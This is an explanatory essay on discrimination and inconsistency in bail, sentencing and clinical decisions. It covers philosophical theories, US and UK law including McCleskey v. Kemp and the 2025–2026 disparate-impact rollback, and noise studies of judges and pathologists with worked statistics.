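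In *Born Free and Equal?* (2014), Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen defends a harm-based account of discrimination. Wrongful discrimination is wrong because it makes people worse off, and harm to people who are already badly off counts for more. Detained defendants lose jobs, homes and time with their children, but other people suffer when a released defendant disappears or commits another crime. If members of X are poor, their losses weigh heavily, but if the likely victims are also poor members of X, so do the gains from detention. The balance could favor either detention or release. On this account, an accurate average is better than an inaccurate one only because it leads to fewer harmful mistakes.

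In *Faces of Inequality* (2020), Sophia Moreau argues that discrimination involves several distinct wrongs, each a way of failing to treat people as equals: subordinating a social group, taking away a person's deliberative freedom, and denying access to a basic good. Deliberative freedom is the freedom to plan one's life without having to treat a trait such as race as a burden. A member of X who stays away from a lawful protest, because an arrest would harm him more than it would harm others, has lost some of this freedom. A jail full of members of X may also mark the group as inferior, and liberty before trial is plausibly a good that people need in order to live as equals. The bail judge could therefore commit all three wrongs.

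### What is wrong with a true generalisation?

Frederick Schauer, an American legal scholar, argued in *Profiles, Probabilities, and Stereotypes* (2003) that nearly all evidence about people rests on generalisation. A judge who detains a man because he missed three court dates relies on how people with three missed dates usually behave. Lippert-Rasmussen has used a similar point to argue against a right to be treated as an individual. Eidelson can reply that the man is responsible for missing the dates but not for belonging to X.

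This is a good reply to the careless judge. But suppose the judge has weighed every choice recorded in the file, and members of X are still five percentage points more likely to abscond. Eidelson would have little to object to, Hellman and Moreau would still object if X is a subordinated group, and Lippert-Rasmussen would have to weigh the consequences. The theories disagree most in this case, and the same problem arises with a statistical model that already uses the whole file.

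None of the theories handles every case well. If the judge uses the group average secretly, it is unclear how the social meaning of her practice could demean anyone, though Hellman can say that an act's meaning doesn't depend on an audience. Lippert-Rasmussen's theory has trouble with a bigoted judge who detains a man out of contempt on the night his apartment building burns down. The detention saves the man's life, yet most people would say that the judge wronged him. One could answer that the detention was expected to harm him, but contempt seems objectionable even without expected harm. Moreau's list covers both cases but doesn't rank the wrongs when they conflict, as they would if detaining some members of X protected others from crime.

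### Compounding an earlier injustice

The theories so far mostly concern decisions that use group membership openly. Many disparities come from neutral-looking facts, and Hellman later addressed these, notably in *Indirect Discrimination and the Duty to Avoid Compounding Injustice* (2018). In her main example, some American insurers used to charge more to people whose partners had beaten them, because past victims of domestic violence are more likely to be injured again. The prediction was accurate and the insurers hadn't caused the violence, but they treated an injustice someone had suffered as a reason to make her worse off again. Hellman thinks people have a duty to avoid doing this, though weightier reasons can override it.

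The same argument applies to bail. Suppose defendants without a fixed address miss court more often, and many members of group X have no fixed address because landlords refuse to rent to them. A judge who detains people for lacking an address then adds time in jail to the harm the landlords did, even if she doesn't know which group a defendant belongs to.

Lippert-Rasmussen questioned in a 2023 article whether there is any such duty. Comparing two defendants who pose the same risk and have no address gives one reason for doubt. A racist landlord turned one away, and a flood destroyed the other's home. Both are equally badly off and neither is to blame, so it is hard to see why the judge should release the first and detain the second. Hellman can answer that detaining the first would involve the judge in the landlord's wrong, whereas nobody wronged the flood victim. That difference seems real,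 but perhaps small beside the months in jail that both men face. The judge would also need to know why each defendant had no address, which case files seldom record. The argument is more useful to whoever writes the bail rules, who can ask how people generally come to lack an address and whether a reminder or a bus ticket would get them to court.

### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

American law distinguishes disparate treatment, which is treating someone differently because of their group, from disparate impact, which arises when a neutral-looking rule burdens a group without adequate justification. Disparate treatment covers a judge who uses a person's group membership, while disparate impact may cover one who uses the person's lack of an address.

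An accurate generalisation about a group is a poor defence to disparate treatment. In *Los Angeles Department of Water and Power v. Manhart* (1978), a city department made women pay almost 15% more than men into their pensions because women live longer on average. The Supreme Court accepted the average but still found unlawful discrimination, because many individual women would not outlive the average man. Two years earlier, in *Craig v. Boren*, the Court struck down an Oklahoma law that let women buy weak beer at 18 but made men wait until 21. The state had shown that police arrested 2% of men aged 18 to 20 for drunk driving, compared with 0.18% of women that age. The men's rate was about eleven times the women's, but the law still burdened 98 men for every 2 it was aimed at. A bail judge who openly used race would face a stricter test than Oklahoma did and would almost certainly fail it.

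Disparate impact entered the law through *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* in 1971 (Greenberg Traurig, *President Trump Signs Executive Order Regarding Disparate-Impact Liability*). Duke Power required a high-school diploma or passing test scores for its better jobs. In North Carolina, 34% of white men and 12% of Black men had finished high school, and employees without diplomas were already doing the work satisfactorily. The Court held that an employer's good intentions did not make such a requirement lawful if it had not been shown to relate to the job. In 1991, Congress added the doctrine to Title VII, the part of the Civil Rights Act that covers employment.

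In a disparate-impact case, the worker must first show that a particular practice causes the disparity. The employer must then prove that the practice is related to the job and necessary to the business. An employer who proves this isn't liable, as the law firm Potomac Law notes, but the worker can still win by identifying an equally useful practice with a smaller disparity that the employer refuses to adopt. In a disparate-treatment case, the employer need only offer a legitimate reason, and the worker has to prove that it is a pretext. So when nobody can establish why a gap exists, the employer tends to lose an impact case but win a treatment case.

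The Constitution offers only the narrower protection against decisions by the state. In *Washington v. Davis* (1976), the Supreme Court held that a racially unequal effect does not by itself violate the Equal Protection Clause, and that a claimant must prove a discriminatory purpose. Suppose 30% of group X and 10% of group Y lack a fixed address, and a court detains everyone without one. The court would have to justify its rule under a test like Title VII's, but under the Constitution defendants would have to show that the court adopted the rule because it would burden group X.

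### McCleskey v. Kemp

Purpose is especially hard to prove when many people each make a few decisions. In 1978 a Georgia jury convicted Warren McCleskey, a Black man, of murdering Frank Schlatt, a white police officer, during the robbery of an Atlanta furniture store, and sentenced him to death. McCleskey challenged the sentence with a study by David Baldus, Charles Pulaski and George Woodworth of more than 2,000 Georgia murder cases from the 1970s. For each case they recorded the race of the defendant and victim, whether the prosecutor sought death, the sentence, and about 230 other features that might explain it.

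The unadjusted figures were as follows:

| Defendant and victim | Prosecutor sought death | Death sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Black defendant, white victim | 70% | 22% |
| White defendant, white victim | 32% | 8% |
| White defendant, Black victim | 19% | 3% |
| Black defendant, Black victim | 15% | 1% |

Killers of white victims received death sentences in 11% of cases and killers of Black victims in 1%. An audit that compared only the defendants' races would have missed this main pattern. It would have shown that white defendants received death sentences more often than Black defendants, at 7% against 4%. Most killers and victims were of the same race, so the low rate for killings of Black victims lowered the average for Black defendants.

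Some of that gap might come from the crimes themselves, since robberies that end in murder, for instance, may more often have white victims. Baldus and his colleagues therefore fitted models that held other case features constant, though choosing those features is difficult. In the model the courts relied on most, which adjusted for 39 non-racial factors, the odds of a death sentence were 4.3 times as high when the victim was white, but only 1.1 times as high for Black defendants as for white ones.

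The 4.3 is an odds ratio. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't:

odds = p / (1 − p)

If a killer of a Black victim has a 10% chance of a death sentence, the odds are 0.10/0.90, or 0.11. Multiplying these odds by 4.3 gives 0.48 for a killer of a white victim, which is a 32% chance, roughly three times as high. A 1% chance would rise to about 4%, and a 50% chance to 81%. The Supreme Court described killers of white victims as 4.3 times "as likely" to be sentenced to death, which is true only when death sentences are very rare.

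Baldus testified that race mattered mainly in murders of intermediate severity, where prosecutors and juries had a real choice, and little in the mildest and most horrific murders, where nearly everyone would reach the same result. McCleskey's case fell in the middle range, where about 34% of killers of white victims and 14% of killers of Black victims received death sentences.

In April 1987 the Court ruled against McCleskey by five votes to four. The federal trial court had found the study unreliable. Justice Lewis Powell's majority opinion assumed that the study was statistically valid, but held that it didn't prove that anyone had discriminated in McCleskey's own case. Courts had accepted statistics as proof in disputes over hiring and jury selection, but Powell reasoned that those disputes involved fewer decision-makers and fewer relevant factors, while every capital jury is different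 and weighs countless features of one defendant and one crime. He added that the state couldn't call jurors to explain their verdict, or fairly ask prosecutors to defend their choices years later. Because the justice system depends on discretion, Powell required "exceptionally clear proof" before inferring that anyone had abused it.

McCleskey also argued that Georgia itself had discriminated by keeping its death-penalty law. Powell replied that McCleskey would have to show that the legislature kept the law because of its racial effects, not just that it knew about them. The Court also rejected his claim that the risk of racial bias made the punishment cruel and unusual. Powell worried that accepting this claim would let members of any group that statistics showed to be worse off challenge every kind of sentence. Justice William Brennan, dissenting, called this worry "a fear of too much justice".

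Brennan had a good argument from the middle-range figures. If 34 of every 100 killers of white victims are sentenced to death, but only 14 would have been if their victims were Black, then the victim's race decided the outcome for 20 of the 34, or 59%. McCleskey would therefore more likely than not have lived if Schlatt had been Black, which would meet the standard of proof in most civil cases.

The calculation has two weak points. It treats the white-victim and Black-victim cases as otherwise alike, which the researchers could approach but not guarantee. It also averages over the whole state. The same gap could arise because all Georgia prosecutors were slightly biased or because some were heavily biased, and in the second case McCleskey's own prosecutor might have been fair. Local figures were too sparse to settle this. Of 17 people charged with killing police officers in Fulton County,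 where McCleskey was tried, only he and one other defendant reached a sentencing hearing on the death penalty. The other defendant had killed a Black officer and got life, which is suggestive, but two cases are too few for statistical analysis. Powell thus demanded proof about the particular decision-makers that a jury can almost never generate, because it decides one case and disbands.

It is also not obvious whom the disparity wronged. The philosopher Chaim Gans argues that unequal treatment wrongs only people whose own treatment is unjust. If he is right, and McCleskey deserved death, then McCleskey could not complain that other killers were treated leniently. The legal scholar Randall Kennedy argued in 1988 that the pattern wronged Black communities in Georgia, because the state took the killing of their members less seriously. Hellman's theory fits that complaint well. A court can't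 easily remedy that wrong by sparing a man who killed a white officer, but Justice John Paul Stevens suggested that Georgia could limit the death penalty to the gravest murders, where the race effect disappeared.

Georgia executed McCleskey in 1991. Powell, by then retired, told his biographer that year that he would change his vote in the case if he could.

### The American retreat from disparate impact

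After *McCleskey*, people who objected to unequal effects in courts and hospitals had to rely on law other than the Constitution. One option was Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, which bans race discrimination in programmes that receive federal money. The statute covers only intentional discrimination, but for decades federal departments had regulations under it that also covered unequal effects. The Supreme Court held in *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001) that private people could not sue under those regulations, which left enforcement to the departments.

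On 23 April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which made it federal policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability "to the maximum degree possible". According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Landmark Order to Restore Equality of Opportunity* (2025), the order told agencies to give disparate-impact enforcement low priority, reassess pending cases and repeal or amend the Title VI regulations. The Leadership Conference, a civil-rights coalition, objected in *Trump's Executive Order* that the order also pushed agencies to ask courts to lift settlements already won.

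The Department of Justice (2025) followed on 10 December 2025 with a rule, effective the same day, that deleted the ban on "criteria or methods of administration which have the effect of" discriminating by race, colour or national origin. The department argued that Congress had prohibited only intentional discrimination, and that fear of liability drives organisations to balance their results by race, which it regarded as intentional discrimination. It considered the argument that unequal effects can expose subtle or hidden intent, but judged the ban's benefits too small. Statistics can still be used as evidence of intent.

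It is unclear how much this changed in practice. The department described its enforcement since *Sandoval* as "minimal and sporadic". It had just over 100 active Title VI investigations and reviews from 2020 to 2024, and didn't record how many concerned effects alone. The argument about racial balancing has some force, since the easiest way to remove a gap in results is to apply different standards to different groups. But a bail court could also respond to a gap by sending text reminders to everybody, which involves no racial standard. The law firm Pillsbury also pointed out a tension with the Attorney General's July 2025 advice that recipients of federal money evaluate the racial impact of neutral criteria.

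The Department of Transportation (2026) copied the rule in June 2026, and the Department of Education (2026) and the health department, HHS, did so in July. HHS promised not to press doctors and hospitals to "sort people by race to satisfy a statistic", but it will still consider disparities alongside other evidence of intent. LeadingAge, an association of care providers for older people, noted that HHS issued its rule without public consultation. When the Justice Department acted, the National Health Law Program had warned that patients would lose a way to challenge delayed treatment or reduced access without proving intent.

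Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII, so an executive order can't remove it. As of December 2026, a worker can still sue over a hiring test on that basis. A patient or defendant burdened by a neutral rule in a federally funded hospital or court has much less recourse under Title VI, because *Sandoval* blocks private suits over disparate impact and the main departments no longer treat it as a violation.

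### Tools that help doctors decide

One health regulation still addresses how clinicians reach decisions. Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 health-insurance law, prohibits discrimination by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability in federally funded health care. A rule under it, reproduced in the eCFR's *Nondiscrimination in Health Programs or Activities* (2024), applies that ban to "patient care decision support tools". These include any automated or non-automated method that supports clinical decisions, such as a computer program or a paper flowchart. Since 1 May 2025, hospitals and other providers have had to make reasonable efforts to identify which of their tools use inputs that measure a protected trait, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from each of those tools. The European Union regulates some of the same software through its AI Act.

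A federal court in Mississippi struck out parts of the wider rule in October 2025, but only so far as they extended sex discrimination to cover gender identity. In a June 2026 notice in the Federal Register (2026), HHS did not list the provision on decision tools among the parts struck out, and said that the rest of the rule remains in force.

The duty to search for risky tools depends on the tools' inputs. It clearly covers a kidney-function formula with a separate term for Black patients. It may not cover a formula that uses postcodes, because postcodes don't measure race, even if they correlate closely with it. The general ban still covers both formulas, but the section 1557 rule takes its detailed prohibitions on race discrimination from the Title VI regulations, which HHS rewrote in July 2026. A patient harmed by the postcode formula will therefore probably find it harder to object based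 on unequal effects alone.

### Pre-sentence reports in England and Wales

In 2025, people in England and Wales disagreed over a group-based rule meant to help minorities. Before sentencing, a court may ask the probation service for a pre-sentence report on the offender's circumstances. On 5 March the Sentencing Council, which writes guidelines for judges, published a guideline listing offenders for whom a report would normally be necessary. The list included women, young adults, pregnant offenders and people from ethnic, cultural or faith minorities.

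Politicians from several parties accused the Council of creating "two-tier" justice, according to Dods Political Intelligence's *Sentencing Guidelines (Pre-sentence Reports) Bill Briefing*. The Council refused to change the text, but suspended it the day before it was due to take effect on 1 April, after the government promised emergency legislation. The justice secretary, Shabana Mahmood, told the Commons that "standing before a judge, we are all equal", regardless of colour or faith, in a speech reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Sentencing Guidelines (Pre-sentence Reports) Bill*. A report can persuade a judge to choose a community sentence over prison, so a white offender without one could be at a disadvantage. Mahmood also argued that Parliament, not the Council, should decide whether to treat groups differently.

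Defenders of the guideline answered that a report gives the court information and does not in itself lighten the sentence. Courts in England and Wales had been sending some minority offenders to prison more often than white ones, and the Council thought judges would sentence better if they knew more about offenders. The charity Working Chance's *A step backward* (2025) warned that the new law would leave judges less informed. In the Lords, one speaker quoted in Westminster Brief's *Sentencing Guidelines (Pre-sentence Reports) Bill* (2025) complained that the emergency timetable had cut short reflection and consultation.

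The Lords agreed to none of the amendments put to them, and the Bill became law on 19 June 2025, according to UK Parliament's *Sentencing Guidelines (Pre-sentence Reports) Act 2025* (2025). Guidelines on pre-sentence reports may no longer contain provisions "framed by reference to different personal characteristics of an offender", which include race, religion or belief, and cultural background. The restriction applies to the guidelines, so a judge can still order a report on a minority defendant whose circumstances call for one. In *Amendments to be made to sentencing guidelines* (2025), the Sentencing Council announced that it would revise its guidelines to match.

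Eidelson's theory gives reasons both for and against the guideline. A pre-sentence report is the kind of individual evidence he wants judges to weigh, but the guideline used group membership to help decide who would normally get one. If every offender at risk of prison got a report, the objection about unequal treatment would disappear and minority defendants would still have theirs. That would require enough probation officers to write them, and neither the guideline nor the Act provided any.

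## Experiments with identical case files

David Baldus and his colleagues had to adjust for dozens of differences between Georgia's murder cases, and could never be sure they had accounted for them all. An experimenter can avoid this problem by controlling what the case file says. If fifty judges read the same file and give different sentences, differences between cases can't be the reason. If half of them read that the defendant is Black and half that he is white, with nothing else changed, a gap between the halves must come from chance or from how judges respond to race. Researchers have learned a lot from both designs, but they still disagree about what the results mean.

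### Fifty judges and twenty files

In 1973 the chief judge of the Second Circuit, which covers the federal courts of New York, Connecticut and Vermont, appointed a committee on sentencing. Marvin Frankel led the group that planned an experiment on the circuit's own judges. For *The Second Circuit Sentencing Study*, Partridge and Eldridge (1974) sent fifty judges five pre-sentence reports a week for six weeks. The first twenty reports came from real cases. Probation officers chose reports that judges wouldn't find unusual, and the researchers changed the names and other identifying details.

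The judges disagreed widely. Their sentences ranged from 3 years in prison to 20 years plus a $65,000 fine in an extortion case, and from 5 to 18 years in a bank robbery case. In 16 of the 20 cases, they split over whether the offender should go to prison. They still split in 12 cases when the five harshest and five most lenient sentences in each were excluded, so a few unusually harsh or lenient judges can't explain the disagreement. Experienced judges agreed no more than new ones did.

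Only three of the fifty judges in the experiment were consistently severe or lenient, although lawyers often talk of hanging judges and soft judges. Partridge and Eldridge ranked the judges from 1 (harshest) to 50 (most lenient) in each of 13 cases. Twenty-nine judges had an average rank within three places of the middle, yet 26 of those 29 were among the ten harshest in at least one case and among the ten most lenient in another.

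A judge who reads a paper file knows that nobody will go to prison. Partridge and Eldridge thought the judges probably took less care than they would in court, which might exaggerate their disagreement. But the sentences varied just as much in eight types of case that nearly all the judges knew well. Identical files also remove one source of real disagreement, since probation officers would normally describe the same defendant differently. Parole, however, narrowed the differences in time served. In the extortion case, the minimum time before parole ranged from one year to six years and eight months.

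### The noise formula

Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein (2021), in *Noise*, popularised experiments of this kind as "noise audits". They also explained how noise contributes to error. Where a correct answer exists, the average squared error splits exactly into two parts:

average squared error = bias² + noise²

Suppose a tumour is 3 cm wide and three doctors estimate it at 3, 4 and 5 cm. Their errors are 0, 1 and 2, so the average squared error is (0 + 1 + 4)/3, or 1.67. Their average estimate is 4 cm, so the bias is 1. The estimates differ from that average by −1, 0 and 1, so noise² is 2/3, or 0.67. Bias² and noise² add up to the average squared error of 1.67. If all three doctors said 4 cm, the noise would be zero and the average squared error would fall to 1, even though none of them would now have the right answer.

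Noise has parts of its own. Level noise arises because some judges are harsher than others on average. Pattern noise arises because judges differ over which cases deserve harshness, like the judges who were tough on white-collar offenders and easy on drug traffickers. Some of that pattern is stable, since it reflects a judge's settled views. The rest is occasion noise, meaning that the same judge would decide the same case differently on another day. The squares again add up:

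noise² = level noise² + stable pattern noise² + occasion noise²

### The formula applied to 208 judges

For *Sentence Decisionmaking* (Clancy, Bartolomeo and colleagues, 1981), interviewers visited 264 federal judges in 1979 and asked them to sentence the offenders in sixteen invented cases. The main results cover 208 of the judges. Each case was a card with seven facts. One card described a bank robber aged 18 to 24 with no record, who followed the lead of others, pleaded guilty, and took part in a robbery that took less than $1,000 and left a victim seriously hurt. The judges unanimously chose prison in only three of the sixteen cases, according to a University of Chicago podcast with Sunstein.

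The average prison term was seven years. Clancy and colleagues measured how far each sentence lay from that average, squared the distances, and divided the total among its sources. Differences between the cases accounted for 45%, differences in the judges' average severity for 21%, and interactions, mostly between judges and cases, for the remaining 34%. There were 3,328 sentences (208 × 16). Dividing each sum of squares by that number and taking the square root gives the noise in years, if one treats all the interaction as disagreement between judges:

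level noise = √(23,916 / 3,328) = 2.7 years

pattern noise, stable and occasion together = √(37,985 / 3,328) = 3.4 years

total noise = √(2.7² + 3.4²) = 4.3 years

Next Big Idea Club's *Noise*, a summary of the book, puts the average difference between the sentences of two randomly chosen judges at 3.5 years. That is smaller than usually expected with total noise of 4.3 years, perhaps because the noise calculation squares each deviation and so gives extra weight to a few very long sentences. Both figures are large compared with the average sentence of seven years. The judges' bias in the case of the young bank robber can't be calculated, because nobody knows the correct sentence.

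Each judge saw each case only once, so the survey couldn't measure occasion noise directly, but it allows a rough estimate. Clancy and colleagues attributed 22.8 of the 34 percentage points to judges giving different weights to six facts, above all to whether the crime was robbery or fraud. Some of that must be chance, because sixteen sentences allow fifteen independent comparisons per judge, so six facts would account for about 6/15, or 40%, of any purely random scatter. If the 11.2 points that the six facts left unexplained are the other 60%, the random scatter is about 19 points in total, and stable differences in weight account for the remaining 15 or so.

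| Source of noise | Share of all variation in prison terms | In years |
|---|---|---|
| Level noise | 21% | 2.7 |
| Stable pattern noise | about 15% | 2.3 |
| Occasion noise and unexplained reactions | about 19% | 2.5 |
| Total | 55% | 4.3 |

The interviewers also asked what each sentence was meant to achieve. In most of the cases, no single aim, such as deterrence or rehabilitation, had majority support among the judges. Where the aim made a clear difference, judges who wanted to keep the offender away from the public usually gave the longest terms, and those who wanted to rehabilitate him the shortest. This supports Stith and Cabranes's argument that judges with different purposes will disagree about which cases are alike. However, the judges named their aims after choosing the sentence, so some may have been rationalising.

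### Judges who disagree with themselves

McFatter (1986), in *Sentencing Disparity*, measured occasion noise directly. Nine state judges, six from Louisiana and three from Texas, sentenced the same offenders on two occasions for 13 crimes. For most of the crimes, the disparity came mainly from the judges' own inconsistency, and less from differences in their general severity or their views of particular crimes. The sample was very small, but a judge who gives different sentences for the same file on different days can hardly defend both on principle.

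Inconsistency can also make people who share the same principles appear to disagree about them. Doherty, Stewart and Holzworth (2021), in *"Noise" and Social Judgment Theory*, give an approximate formula:

correlation between two judges ≈ G × R₁ × R₂

R₁ and R₂ measure how closely each judge's decisions follow that judge's own usual weighting of the facts, and G measures how similar the two weightings are. Even if the weightings are identical, so that G is 1, the correlation between the judges' decisions is only 0.49 when each judge's consistency is 0.7. That level of consistency is realistic, since 16 insurance managers who rated job applicants in an experiment that Doherty helped to run had consistencies between 0.45 and 0.70.

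### A sentencing exam in Poland

A judge who reads a short hypothetical case has to imagine the missing details, and may not try very hard. *Noise in judicial decision-making* (Uhl and Pickett, 2026) avoided both problems by using an exam for early-career judges in Poland, whose careers depended partly on the result. All 232 candidates received the same court file of more than 100 pages and had 390 minutes to write a sentencing judgement and justify it at length.

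Even so, they disagreed about the type of punishment. According to Cambridge's Institute of Criminology, where Uhl is a doctoral student, 54% of the candidates gave a suspended prison sentence, 30% community service, 9% immediate prison and 5% a fine. Two random candidates would choose the same type of sentence about 39% of the time (0.54² + 0.30² + 0.09² + 0.05²). Those who chose the same type often disagreed about the amount. Prison terms ran from a few months to several years, and the largest fines were many times the smallest.

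The long file and the high stakes make it hard to blame the scatter on missing facts or inattention. The candidates were also at a similar stage in their careers, so differences in experience can't explain much of it. Writing for examiners could have changed their answers, but probably towards a safe, conventional sentence. The exam's main limitation is that each candidate decided one case once, so we can't tell how much of the scatter was level, pattern or occasion noise.

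### Pathologists and breast biopsies

Medicine more often has a correct answer, or something close to one. Elmore, Longton and colleagues (2015), in *Diagnostic Concordance Among Pathologists Interpreting Breast Biopsy Specimens*, had 115 American pathologists read slides from 60 biopsies each, out of a set of 240. Three experts had already agreed on a reference diagnosis for every biopsy. The pathologists matched it 75% of the time overall, but their success depended heavily on the diagnosis:

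| Reference diagnosis | Same diagnosis | Less serious diagnosis | More serious diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign, no abnormal cells | 87% | – | 13% |
| Atypia (abnormal cells, not cancer) | 48% | 35% | 17% |
| Cancer cells confined to the milk ducts | 84% | 13% | 3% |
| Invasive cancer | 96% | 4% | – |

For atypia, the mistakes were more often towards the less serious diagnosis, so there was bias as well as noise. This finding of bias assumes the reference diagnoses were right. But all three experts had agreed on only 75% of the biopsies before discussing them, so the "correct" diagnosis for a borderline slide may be partly a convention.

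Two years later, Jackson and colleagues reported on 49 of these pathologists, who had read the same slides again after at least nine months. With atypia, they repeated their own earlier diagnosis 53% of the time, while two different pathologists agreed 43% of the time. Persuading pathologists to adopt the same criteria would probably help less with these slides than one might hope, because they apply even their own criteria unreliably.

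### When disagreement isn't error

Prospect's *Signal failure* (2021), a review of *Noise*, points out that the error formula needs a true value, which a prison sentence doesn't have. Kahneman and colleagues concede in the book that the formula "does not apply to evaluative judgments". The reviewer adds that errors in opposite directions may have very different consequences. An engineer who underestimates the load a lift can carry wastes some money, but one who overestimates it may kill the passengers. Engineers who all settle on a figure slightly too high could therefore do more harm than engineers whose estimates are scattered. In one study, two psychiatrists agreed on the diagnosis of only half of 426 patients, but the reviewer similarly worries that forcing psychiatrists to agree might just make them wrong in the same way.

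So the formula gives a good reason to reduce noise in measuring tumours, but a much weaker reason to reduce it in sentencing. Anyone who calls scatter in sentencing a flaw needs a separate argument that it wrongs people, and Waldron and Gans disagreed about whether it does.

Doherty and colleagues have a different objection. They think a judge's stable pattern shouldn't be called "noise", because it reflects the judge's goals, values and training, and often an honest difference of opinion. A conservative judge may consistently give long terms, for example, because he believes in deterrence. The 1981 survey gives them some support. Among 116 of the judges, about 40% of the variation in average prison time was associated with region, politics, and views about the aims of punishment and how well the courts achieved them.

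They also describe how an agency can use such differences. Investigators at the US trucking regulator were imposing different fines for identical safety violations. Facilitators asked them to set fines for the same cases, calculated the weight each investigator gave to factors such as past conduct, and showed them the results. The investigators hadn't known how far their weights differed. They argued openly about the differences and eventually agreed on a common formula.

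In an email to the critics, Kahneman (2022) accepted much of this. He agreed that the book's pattern noise is partly what they call policy. He said he had spent months trying to explain their approach to general readers before giving up. But he kept the definition of noise as "unwanted variability" in a system where individuals speak for an organisation and people expect them to speak with one voice.

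This reply works well for the trucking investigators, since the fine comes from the agency and the companies have no reason to care who calculated it. It works less well for judges because, although a sentence is the state's punishment, the law gives judges independence and discretion partly so that they won't all follow one person's view. Two surgeons who favour different treatments when the evidence is evenly balanced don't seem to be deciding on an organisation's behalf. Occasion noise is easier to condemn, because it doesn't reflect any opinion the judge or doctor holds.

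### Changing only the patient or defendant

The last ten reports in the 1974 experiment came in two versions, and the researchers randomly split the judges into two groups, each of which received one version of each report. In one report, for example, the defendant was either addicted to heroin or had no record of addiction. The researchers detected no difference between the two groups' sentences. But with so few judges, their test would generally have missed a gap smaller than about 40 percentage points.

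*The Effect of Race and Sex on Physicians' Recommendations for Cardiac Catheterization* (Schulman, Berlin and colleagues, 1999) used the same method to look for discrimination. At two professional meetings, 720 primary-care doctors watched recorded interviews with actors who played patients with chest pain. The eight actors were Black or white, male or female, and presented as 55 or 70 years old. They wore identical gowns and followed the same script. The doctors also saw test results and then decided whether to refer the patient for catheterization, in which a specialist examines the heart's arteries through a thin tube.

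The researchers reported an odds ratio of 0.6 for Black patients compared with white patients, and also 0.6 for women compared with men. Journalists widely took this to mean that doctors were 40% less likely to refer Black patients and women. Schwartz, Woloshin and Welch (1999) corrected them a few months later by setting out the actual referral rates:

| | Men | Women | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| White patients | 90.6% | 90.6% | 90.6% |
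| Black patients | 90.6% | 78.8% | 84.7% |

A referral rate of 90.6% gives odds of 0.906/0.094, or 9.6, and a rate of 84.7% gives odds of 5.5. The ratio of those odds is about 0.6, but the Black patients' chance of referral was only 7% lower. The Supreme Court had confused odds with chances in *McCleskey*, but the same mistake was more misleading here because referral was so common. The *New England Journal of Medicine*, which had published the study, accepted responsibility for the misunderstanding.

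The averages also misled readers by hiding that the whole difference concerned Black women. Doctors referred white men, Black men and white women at exactly the same rate, but Black women's chance of referral was 13% lower. Only two actors played all the Black women, so it is hard to know how much the doctors were responding to race and sex and how much to something about those two people.

A more recent experiment has a similar weakness. Centola, Guilbeault and colleagues (2021) showed 840 clinicians a video of a patient with chest pain, played by either a white man or a Black woman with the same symptoms and clothes. The clinicians were more likely to recommend unsafe undertreatment for the Black woman. Race, sex and the actor all changed together, so we can't tell which of them mattered.

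Other experiments have found no disparity. In *Race and Class*, Robertson, Baughman and Wright (2019) gave 467 American prosecutors a police report in which they varied the suspect's race and social class. Neither had a detectable effect on the charge or the punishment the prosecutors sought. However, prosecutors who suspect they are being tested for racism may treat suspects more fairly than usual.

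Noise is another reason to be careful with such null results. Suppose 200 judges each sentence one offender, with half reading each version of the file, and their sentences vary as much as in the 1981 survey. The standard error of the difference between the two groups' average sentences, which measures how far chance typically moves it, is 4.3 × √(1/100 + 1/100), or about 0.6 years. Researchers usually rule out chance only when the difference is at least about twice that size, so an extra six months in prison for Black defendants would usually go undetected.

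### Kohler-Hausmann and Hu's objection

Issa Kohler-Hausmann, a legal scholar, and Lily Hu, a philosopher, think these experiments rest on a mistaken idea of what race is. In their view, facts such as where a person lives and how the police treat people there are part of what makes race the social category it is. They therefore think that an experimenter who changes only "Black" to "white" in a file also changes what the rest of the file means.

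In one example, a prosecutor reads an arrest file from Brownsville, a poor and mostly Black neighbourhood of Brooklyn. The prosecutor expects a man arrested there to be Black, so a white man is a surprise, and the prosecutor may wonder what he was doing there. The two files differ only in race, but one describes a typical member of a group and the other an unusual one. Kohler-Hausmann concluded in 2019 that researchers can't treat race as an isolated cause or define discrimination as its effect. Calling a decision discriminatory also requires a moral judgement about how people in that social category ought to be treated.

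*Which Effect of Race?* (Leavitt 2026) gives a French example of the same difficulty. In a 2010 experiment, researchers sent employers applications from people of Senegalese origin whose CVs suggested they were either Muslim or Christian, and the Muslim applicants did worse. Keeping the origin the same isolated the effect of religion. But the French debate is mainly about Muslims of North African origin and Christians of European origin, and the experiment included neither.

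The objection is strongest against people who treat a null result as proof that race doesn't matter, and does less to undermine positive results. If a prosecutor charges the Black man and releases the white man on otherwise identical evidence, the Black man has a serious complaint, however unusual the white man may be.

### Leavitt's choice of effects

Leavitt accepts that race can include much more than a label, but denies that this rules out measuring its effect. In his view, many experimenters and their critics share a mistaken assumption, that a causal effect must hold everything else equal. He writes the prosecutor's response to a file as y(race, v), where v stands for the other facts, such as the neighbourhood and prior record. An effect of race is then any difference of this form:

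y(Black, v) − y(white, v′)

The comparison changes only race if v and v′ are the same, and changes other facts along with race if they differ. Leavitt thinks both comparisons make sense because people assign race by actual or presumed descent. A white man arrested in Brownsville is therefore still white, even though his presence there may be unexpected.

Some invented figures show how much the choice can matter. Suppose prosecutors charge 60% of people arrested in Brownsville and 30% of those arrested on the wealthy Upper East Side, whatever their race. With all else equal, the effect of race is zero. Now suppose that 80% of the Black arrestees come from Brownsville and 20% from the Upper East Side, and that the white arrestees are the reverse. Weighting each group by its own neighbourhoods gives:

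Black arrestees: 0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 30% = 54%

white arrestees: 0.2 × 60% + 0.8 × 30% = 36%

Leavitt calls this 18-point difference a within-race effect. An experimenter can calculate both effects from the same data by randomly assigning prosecutors files with all four combinations of race and neighbourhood, then weighting the results differently for each effect. Leavitt counts both as causal because each compares how the same prosecutors would respond to different files.

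A researcher can also hold some facts equal and let others vary. A study of police violence might compare Black and white civilians who were equally likely to be carrying a weapon openly, but let their clothes and neighbourhoods differ as they do in life. Weapons are held equal because they may justify force. Choosing which facts to hold equal means deciding which ones are allowable reasons for different treatment, and this can be hard. A prior record seems a fair reason for a prosecutor to charge someone, but people in heavily policed neighbourhoods collect longer records for the same behaviour.

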